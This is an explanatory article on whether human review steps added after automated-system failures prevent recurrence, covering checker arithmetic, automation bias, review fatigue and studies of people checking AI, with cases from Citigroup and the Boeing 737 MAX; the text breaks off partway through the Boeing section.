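# Human checkpoints added after failures of automated systems: do they prevent recurrence?

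## What a human checkpoint is and how to tell whether a reform worked

A human checkpoint is a step at which a person must review, approve or be ready to override what an automated system does. For example, a pilot may have to recognise that a flight computer is malfunctioning and switch it off, a trader may have to click "OK" before an order goes to the market, and a programmer may have to approve an AI agent's commands before they run. When an automated system fails and people ask why nobody stopped it, the operator or the regulator often responds by adding a checkpoint. The question is whether this keeps the failure from happening again.

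In May 2022 a mistaken order at Citigroup went through two human checks. A trader in London who meant to sell US$58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and set up a sale of US$444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the British financial regulator's penalty decision, the software displayed 711 warnings in a window that showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode every one that could be overridden. Limits that no trader could override stopped US$248 billion of the order. A final window then showed the remaining total, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

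A *post-incident reform* is a change to a system, its rules or its staffing in response to a specific failure. *Recurrence* is a later failure of the same kind, counted relative to how much people use the system. For example, if a system fails four times in its first million hours of use and six times in the next three million, the failure rate has halved, even though the yearly count may have risen.

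A *rubber stamp* is a checkpoint that approves nearly everything, whether or not it is correct. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves the system's decisions, from a "merely procedural formality", and warns that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight so that its effectiveness depends on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which means a signature alone does not show that a checkpoint works.

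An organisation can respond to a failure by adding a human check, which leaves the system as it was and relies on a person to catch the errors. It can also impose a *hard limit*, a control that stops an action and that the user cannot override, such as a cap on the size of an order. Or it can redesign the system so that it makes the error less often or the error does less damage. An *overridable warning*, which the user can dismiss, counts as a human check because its effect depends on what the person does with it. Trading firms call such a warning a soft block and a hard limit a hard block; the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* distinguishes the two by whether an individual trader can override them.

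The word "oversight" can blur these distinctions. Gaube and colleagues use it both for a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report and for a designer who monitors the system's results over many patients and eventually retrains it. Both may be good ideas, but only the radiologist is a checkpoint. The designer is redesigning the system, which can fail in different ways.

Boeing, Tesla, Ford, the US stock exchanges, Citigroup, the armies that operate Patriot missiles, social media companies, hospitals and the makers of AI agents have all had to choose among these repairs after a failure. They often made several at once. If a manufacturer rewrites the software, adds a limit and retrains the operators in the same year, and the failures then stop, nobody can tell from the accident record which change stopped them.

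### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and a person checks each one. Three numbers determine what happens to accuracy:

- *p*, the system's error rate
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of the system's errors that the checker catches
- *f*, the false reversal rate: the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly overturns

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, look at oversight in much the same way, as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out real signals from noise. The error rate that remains after the check is

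p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the errors that the checker misses. The second is the correct answers that the checker spoils.

A checker who catches most of a system's errors can still raise the overall error rate. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, and a checker catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the checker misses 40 of them. The other 9,900 are right, but the checker overturns 198 of those. That leaves 238 errors, or 2.38%, compared with 1% without the checker.

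Because correct outputs vastly outnumber wrong ones, even a small *f* adds many errors. This checker would avoid lowering accuracy only if *f* were about 0.6% or less. If engineers then improved the system until it erred once in a thousand times, the limit for the same checker would fall to about 0.06%, or 6 correct outputs overturned in every 10,000. So the more accurate the system already is, the harder it is for a human check to improve its accuracy.

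The check can still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. The checker in the example prevents 60 missed errors but makes 198 false reversals, so the check does more good than harm if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a false reversal (leaving aside the checker's wages). Trading easily meets this condition. Stopping a good order usually causes a delay and some annoyance, while the order of May 2022 cost Citigroup US$48 million. Where a false reversal means leaving a sick patient untreated, the check can do more harm than good.

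Whether a checkpoint is worthwhile also depends on the checker's time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking an AI's drafts saves time overall. In Lijo's example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

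Real checkers sometimes make things worse, as the imaginary one does. In an experiment on lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), the more accurate of two models was right 90% of the time on its own, while people who saw its predictions before deciding were right 76% of the time. By a rough calculation with the formula, the participants overturned about 16% of the model's correct answers if they caught none of its errors, and more if they caught some.

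People are bad at spotting lies, so this is close to a worst case. The broader evidence is milder but points the same way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. I would not rely on the exact size, because results varied enormously between experiments and many of the tasks were nothing like approving or rejecting an output. The performance scores also did not account for which mistakes were more serious.

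Checkers also vary widely around the average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide on bail after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A reform that only requires a human checker could therefore end up with either kind.

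Organisations often respond to a weak checker by adding another. Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If they work independently, both miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If the second just copies the first, the pair still misses 40%. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. They get closer to 16% when the second person makes an *independent check*, which means working from separate information and reaching an answer before seeing the first one.

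Even independent checkers wrongly overturn some correct outputs, so the rule for combining their opinions can matter as much as having a second opinion. If either checker can overturn an output, and each wrongly overturns 2% of correct ones, together they overturn almost 4%, and the remaining error in the example rises to about 4.1%. If both must agree to overturn an output, they miss 64% of errors but almost never overturn a correct output, and the remaining error is about 0.7%, which is better than with no check.

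### Why a quiet year proves little

The obvious way to judge a reform is to count failures before and after it. This goes wrong surprisingly easily.

If 100 identical systems each average 0.5 incidents a year, and the incidents fall at random, then in any given year about 61 systems will have none, 30 will have one, and nine will have two or more. Those nine average 2.2 incidents each, and they are the ones that make the news and get a reform. The next year they will again average about 0.5, a fall of about 77%, even if the reform had no effect.

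Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, so the next result tends to be more ordinary. Post-incident reforms are especially prone to this effect because a bad run prompts them. Some real systems have bad years because they are worse than others, so regression is usually smaller than in the example.

Road safety researchers have dealt with this for decades, because councils tend to put speed cameras where crashes have just happened. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) reports that Linda Mountain's team at the University of Liverpool found a 50% fall in accidents after cameras were installed, but only a 19% fall after allowing for regression to the mean. More than half of the apparent benefit was therefore due to chance. The corrected effect is sometimes larger. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review*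 (2025) credits mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York with a 36% reduction in casualties after accounting for regression to the mean and the general trend.

The cleanest remedy is a comparison group of similar systems with similarly bad records that did not get the reform. If they improve just as much, the reform probably did nothing. Mountain points out that road researchers seldom get such a group because leaving dangerous sites untreated could lead to deaths. Her team instead estimated how many accidents to expect at each site, given its road type and traffic, and measured the change from that estimate. For automated systems, a company that has not yet adopted the reform, or a country whose regulator did not require it, can sometimes serve as the comparison.

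Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether a reform worked. Suppose a system averages one incident a year and a reform has no effect. The chance of a clean first year is still 37%, of two clean years in a row 14%, and of three just under 5%. So it takes three clean years to reject "no effect" at the usual 5% level. For a system that used to fail once a decade, it takes thirty, and the system will probably have been replaced by then.

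Doctors know a version of this as the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The same rule applies when deciding whether to drop a check. To show that an AI's drafts fall below the 0.85% error rate in Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 of them and find no errors.

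A single recurrence doesn't prove that a reform failed either. If incidents happened once a year on average and a reform halved that rate, the chance of three years without one would still be only 22%. But a very fast recurrence can be evidence against a large improvement. If a reform had cut the rate to one failure in fifty years, the chance of another within five months would be under 1%.

### Approval rates and detection rates

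When a checkpoint approves 99% of what it sees, critics tend to call it a rubber stamp. The approval rate alone cannot settle that. Here are four checkers of a system that is wrong 1% of the time:

| Checker | Approval rate | Detection rate | Error after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 1% of outputs at random | 99% | 1% | 1.98% |
| The checker from the example above | 97.4% | 60% | 2.38% |
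| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The perfect checker and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate.

Approval rates also depend on what one counts. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests to monitor suspected foreign agents, has long been accused of rubber-stamping them. It checks officials rather than machines, but the same measurement problem applies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. But the government must submit a draft at least a week before the final application, and can change or withdraw it after hearing the court's concerns. Counted from the drafts, which also include requests for physical searches, there were 257 proposals. The court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright.

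The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in its report for 2024, counts only substantive modifications, such as changing the description of a target or shortening the surveillance. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that Judge Boasberg, who sat on the court, cited a modification rate of about 20% in rejecting the charge that it was a rubber stamp. The figures show that the judges read the applications and push back, but not how many unjustified applications get through, which one would need to know to judge how well the check works.

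An organisation can measure the detection rate directly with a *seeded error test*, in which it places known errors in the review queue and counts how many the checkers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, recommends tracking this rate over time, along with how often reviewers override the machine compared with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". The paper also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which makes the check more independent and leaves evidence of whether they disagreed.

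Checkers' own assessments are a poor measure of how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence) and review fatigue (the loss of scrutiny over many similar approvals) can both lower the detection rate without the checker noticing.

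Seeded tests will overstate how well a checkpoint works if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers can tell they are being tested. Small tests are also imprecise. Catching 12 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%. The test also has to include correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. Still, a reviewer can face a hundred planted errors in a month, while the failure that prompted the reform might not recur for ten years.

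## Why people who check automated systems miss errors

A seeded error test can show that checkers miss errors, but not why. Psychologists have studied the reasons since the 1940s, first in radar operators on long watches, later in pilots, and in the last few years in doctors and programmers who check AI. They have found several causes, which need different remedies. For example, fewer alerts may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who lacks the skill to recognise an error.

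### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid make two characteristic kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an *error of commission*, they follow the aid's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

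The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six on average, while students without it missed 3%. For another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 65% of the time, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction.

Attention is a likelier explanation for this than blind faith, because the students underrated the aid. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. But the joystick kept them busy, and the aid gave them a reason to stop looking at the gauges. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also made attention central to their influential 2010 review of the field. Aviation Today (2000) reports two further explanations from Skitka's team: people make less effort when they share a task, and they tend to treat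 a computer as an authority.

Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But a human checkpoint is there for the cases the machine gets wrong, and in those cases the aid made people much less accurate.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. In tests by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of highly computerised aircraft tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

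People can follow a wrong prompt for at least three reasons. They may not look at the other evidence, they may look at it and discount it, or they may look at it without taking it in. A rule requiring people to always cross-check addresses only the first problem.

### Anchoring on an AI's answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and it can affect even people who examine the evidence carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

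With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But whether a sample has more or less than 25% tumour cells matters for genetic testing, and in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert moved from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the AI's estimate was on the right side and the expert moved there from the wrong one. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because estimates by eye vary and no group repeated the task without the AI.

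The researchers also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI, using a simple model:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

The weight *w* runs from 0, for someone who ignores the AI's estimate, to 1, for someone who copies it. The experts' *w* was about 0.44, so an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, crossing the threshold.

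Giving an adviser nearly half the weight is sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and makes different mistakes. The experts still moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Time pressure raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were no more frequent with the countdown, but their average error was 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it.

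The effect was far larger in an experiment with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

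### Doctors checking an AI that gets worse

These experiments used aids whose reliability stayed roughly constant, but people checking a system also have to deal with malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this in a randomised trial with 48 participants. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors.

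Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had preset its answers to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

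Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen and give an answer first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second procedure *cognitive forcing* because it forces people to think about a case before they get advice.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice, so they caught some of its errors but adopted many others.

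The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the share of its answers that participants rejected there, 58%, is a direct measure of the detection rate. For the first block, the formula in the previous section implies that participants rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers (false reversals), depending on how often they caught the one wrong answer.

Deciding first did not give the protection that the researchers expected. In the last block, participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, I would not conclude that deciding first does harm.

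The reason may be a loss of confidence. In the group that decided first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall over the four blocks, but confidence ratings did. As the AI disagreed with them more often, these participants seem to have doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI.

It was reasonable for them to defer to the AI, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If the two make mistakes independently and disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right with a probability of about 86%, so the doctor should usually give way. But if the AI's real accuracy has fallen to 50%, that probability is only 20%. A doctor who relies on the outdated accuracy figure will then usually be wrong to give way, even if the reasoning is sound.

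Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed.

The trial has some limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. The last block combined two kinds of malfunction. The participants had no patient to examine. Almost half had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Real systems tend to fail less dramatically than the one in the trial, which would probably make their failures harder to notice.

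### Long watches and rare errors

Even someone who doesn't trust the machine at all can miss its errors, because it is hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s by asking volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that this decline in *vigilance* is steeper when the signal is rarer and people have to watch for longer. A driver who supervises a self-steering car has much the same task as Mackworth's volunteers.

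Reviewing documents or X-rays differs from the task in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments disappear quickly, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. But rarity still causes people to miss targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their best-known result: people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

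The arithmetic in the previous section kept the detection rate fixed while engineers improved the system, but Wolfe's result suggests that the rate would fall. As a system becomes more reliable, the checker is more likely to miss each remaining error, although the total number of missed errors will usually still fall.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people search differently when targets are rare. They look at fewer objects in each picture, decide sooner that nothing is there, and want stronger evidence before they report a target. As a result, they also raise fewer false alarms. This may suit a checker whose only aim is overall accuracy, but not an airport screener, for whom missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase.

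Studies have found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which describes it as particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of pictures with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

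A second checker can also be less independent when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who work through similar queues with similarly rare targets can come to make the same mistakes, even if they never speak to each other.

Seeded error tests can also overstate the detection rate by making reviewers more alert than in an ordinary week. This may happen if an organisation plants so many errors that they are no longer rare and tells reviewers which ones they missed. The extra alertness would be welcome if the planting were permanent, but permanent planting may not be the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

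People can become less attentive to errors after an automated system gets just one task right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with a coding agent, some of the agent's defects caused a visible test failure and others were hidden. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

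### Review fatigue

Review fatigue comes from the volume of requests. A person who must approve 300 actions in an hour has at most 12 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and warns that this can go on long before any failure gets through. The problem is therefore hard to detect from accident records.

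Repeated false alarms make this worse through what psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. If only one alert in 200 is real, someone who dismisses them all is right 99.5% of the time. Each dismissal also saves a little work immediately, while the harm from a mistake usually comes later and may fall on somebody else. So people learn to click through warnings without deciding to be careless. The Citigroup trader is an extreme case of this.

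*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for this kind of habituation in people who review code with AI. It found a change in behaviour, with an approval rate that followed a steady trend and no sudden break, but no matching decline in the language of the reviews. A manager who read the comments might therefore notice nothing. (The approval rate alone, again, does not prove that scrutiny fell.)

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of AI agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. Approving more actions is therefore not always a sign of neglect. These users may be focusing their attention where they expect trouble, though whether that works depends on whether they can tell where the trouble is.

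### Loss of skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine does the routine work, the operator in charge of it gets less practice and has a vaguer idea of what is going on. Better automation reduces that practice further. When something unusual happens, the operator has to take over in a situation that is harder than the ones the machine could handle.

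Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, and that beginners may never acquire those abilities. The paper draws on studies of many different tasks. There is less direct evidence that checkers catch fewer errors because they have lost skill over the years. Showing this would require studies that follow the same people for a long time.

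If skill protects people from a machine's errors, losing it should make them worse checkers, and the indirect evidence for this is fairly good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The more experienced radiologists and pathologists also relied less on wrong advice.

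Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, expect doctors to get worse at listening to the heart and lungs as digital stethoscopes take over the interpretation. They suggest that doctors should keep practising by comparing the AI's reading with what they hear themselves. In the trial by Schlicker and colleagues, deciding first did not improve accuracy, but they similarly suggest that it might preserve skill.

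### Are experts doing real work less biased?

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have no reason to care about the answer. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why studies of AI that explains its recommendations disagree so much. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, so workers earn more if they finish quickly. Three studies that tested experts on tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also tested such experts.

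This is a good reason to distrust large effects from online experiments. Motivation also seems to matter for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people are less prone to miss them. The pathologists moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 judgements.

But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions affected them badly. Part of the contrast with the pathologists comes from how the researchers counted. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all assisted judgements, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The mammogram figures cover only cases with a wrong suggestion. The pathology figure measures how often harmful switches happen overall, but judging a checkpoint requires figures like the mammogram ones, which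 measure how well doctors cope when the AI fails.

How easily people can check an output probably explains some of what remains. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a radiologist who doubts a rating has no quick way to check it. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, where checking is harder still. An easy check is not enough by itself, though, because Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge and were too busy with the joystick to do it.

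The effect of high stakes is the hardest to settle, because none of the medical experiments put a patient at risk. Doctors might be more careful in real practice, where a mistake could kill someone, but they would also be more tired, more hurried and more used to the AI being right. Expertise and motivation surely reduce the problem, but there is not much evidence that they reduce it enough to rely on a human check alone.

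### Which countermeasures have support

Warnings are easy to give, but they are not enough to stop people from missing errors. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automatic tests covered only basic functions, yet both groups still missed errors. The programmers missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. Feedback looks more promising. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

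Making a named person accountable is a common reform, but one experiment suggests that it can easily fail. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The pattern therefore does not show that an organisation can make people feel accountable by requiring their signature.

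An independent first judgement has more support, despite the heart-sound trial. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) and *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) both cite earlier experiments in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI. Users liked cognitive forcing less than easier interfaces, so they may try to bypass it.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer might work better if their first answer counted for more. In the heart-sound trial, participants could abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. A hospital could instead compare the two answers and send every disagreement to another doctor, who would see neither. In the trial, this would have flagged every case that the AI got wrong and the participant initially got right. The trial did not test this approach, which would require a second reading for every disagreement, including those in which the AI was correct.

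Making answers easier to check also helps. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. A link to the exact line in a patient's record is therefore more useful than a long justification. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail. The test largely detects such defects for the reviewer, so an organisation may benefit more from writing better tests than from asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

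Reducing the number of alerts should reduce fatigue and make real errors a larger share of what reviewers see, as long as most of the removed alerts are false. This approach has less direct evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The filter can also miss errors, and reviewers who see only the cases it selects cannot catch them.

None of these measures would have shown participants in the heart-sound trial that the AI's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers should watch for such changes, since they can see results from many patients. A doctor who has heard ten recordings without learning the true diagnoses can hardly tell 90% accuracy from 60%, but a hospital could do so by counting how often the AI was right in a few hundred cases with confirmed diagnoses.

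## Boeing 737 MAX: pilot instructions after one crash, a redesign after the next

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond if this happened again. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft until Boeing redesigned the software.

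### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose further when it is already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

MCAS depended on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS activated when the measured angle passed a threshold while the autopilot was off and the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were fully retracted.

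If the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, MCAS moves the stabiliser for up to ten seconds, and the nose drops. The pilot can stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS starts again five seconds after the pilot releases them, because the reading is still too high. This cycle can continue until the pilots disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser or lose control. If the sensor were working, the reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its original position.

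Pilots disconnect the motor with two cutout switches. This stops MCAS, but it also disables the switches on the control wheel, so pilots have to move the stabiliser by turning a separate wheel by hand.

The pilots were therefore a safeguard against MCAS from the beginning. Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately.

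### One crew recovered and the next did not

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down.

The crew countered it several times before they noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain turned off its motor with the cutout switches, but when he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately. He turned the motor off again, and they flew the rest of the way using the hand wheel.

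After landing, the crew reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. Mechanics did not find the faulty sensor. The next morning, the aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew.

The second crew had the same false warnings. The captain kept reversing MCAS's movements while the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and read it aloud. Neither used the cutout switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, so they had no description of the system they were countering. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo the movements. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute later, killing all 189 people on board.

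The first crew showed that pilots could save the aircraft without knowing what MCAS was. But the sensor was still faulty when the next crew flew, and the first crew's report had left out the most useful fact, that the cutout switches had worked.

### The FAA's instructions to pilots

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add new instructions to the flight manual within three days. Under the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), pilots must set the cutout switches and leave them that way for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser moves without their command and they see any of nine signs of a faulty angle sensor. The signs include a control column that shakes on one side, speed readings that disagree and an autopilot that won't engage.

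The directive was a modest addition as a human checkpoint, because the pilots were already there and a procedure for a runaway stabiliser already existed. The FAA was trying to make pilots more likely to recognise the problem by telling them when to use that procedure. The software was unchanged and still depended on one sensor. The directive did not name MCAS or require any training. One of the nine signs it listed, an alert that the angle sensors disagreed, appeared only on aircraft with an optional feature that the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

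For the instructions to work, pilots had to notice the stabiliser moving while several alarms were going off. They had to choose this procedure over the ones for a stall or unreliable airspeed, even though the same faulty sensor also made those procedures seem necessary. They then had to carry it out before the forces on the controls became too great. The FAA gave no time limit for these steps.

The NTSB later examined similar assumptions Boeing had made when it certified MCAS. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it had not simulated the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face a shaking control column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. The test resembled a seeded error test in which the planted errors are much easier to spot than the real ones.

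On all three flights on which MCAS misfired, including the one that landed safely, the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect them. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to assess pilots' responses to all the alerts a failure could cause, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB was criticising the original safety assessment, but the directive also relied on pilots to recognise the fault. It warned them about the other alarms, which was an improvement, but did not require anyone to test whether they could follow the instructions while dealing with those alarms.

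### The forecast of 15 more crashes

The FAA called the instructions "interim action", and Boeing began working on new software while the MAX kept flying.

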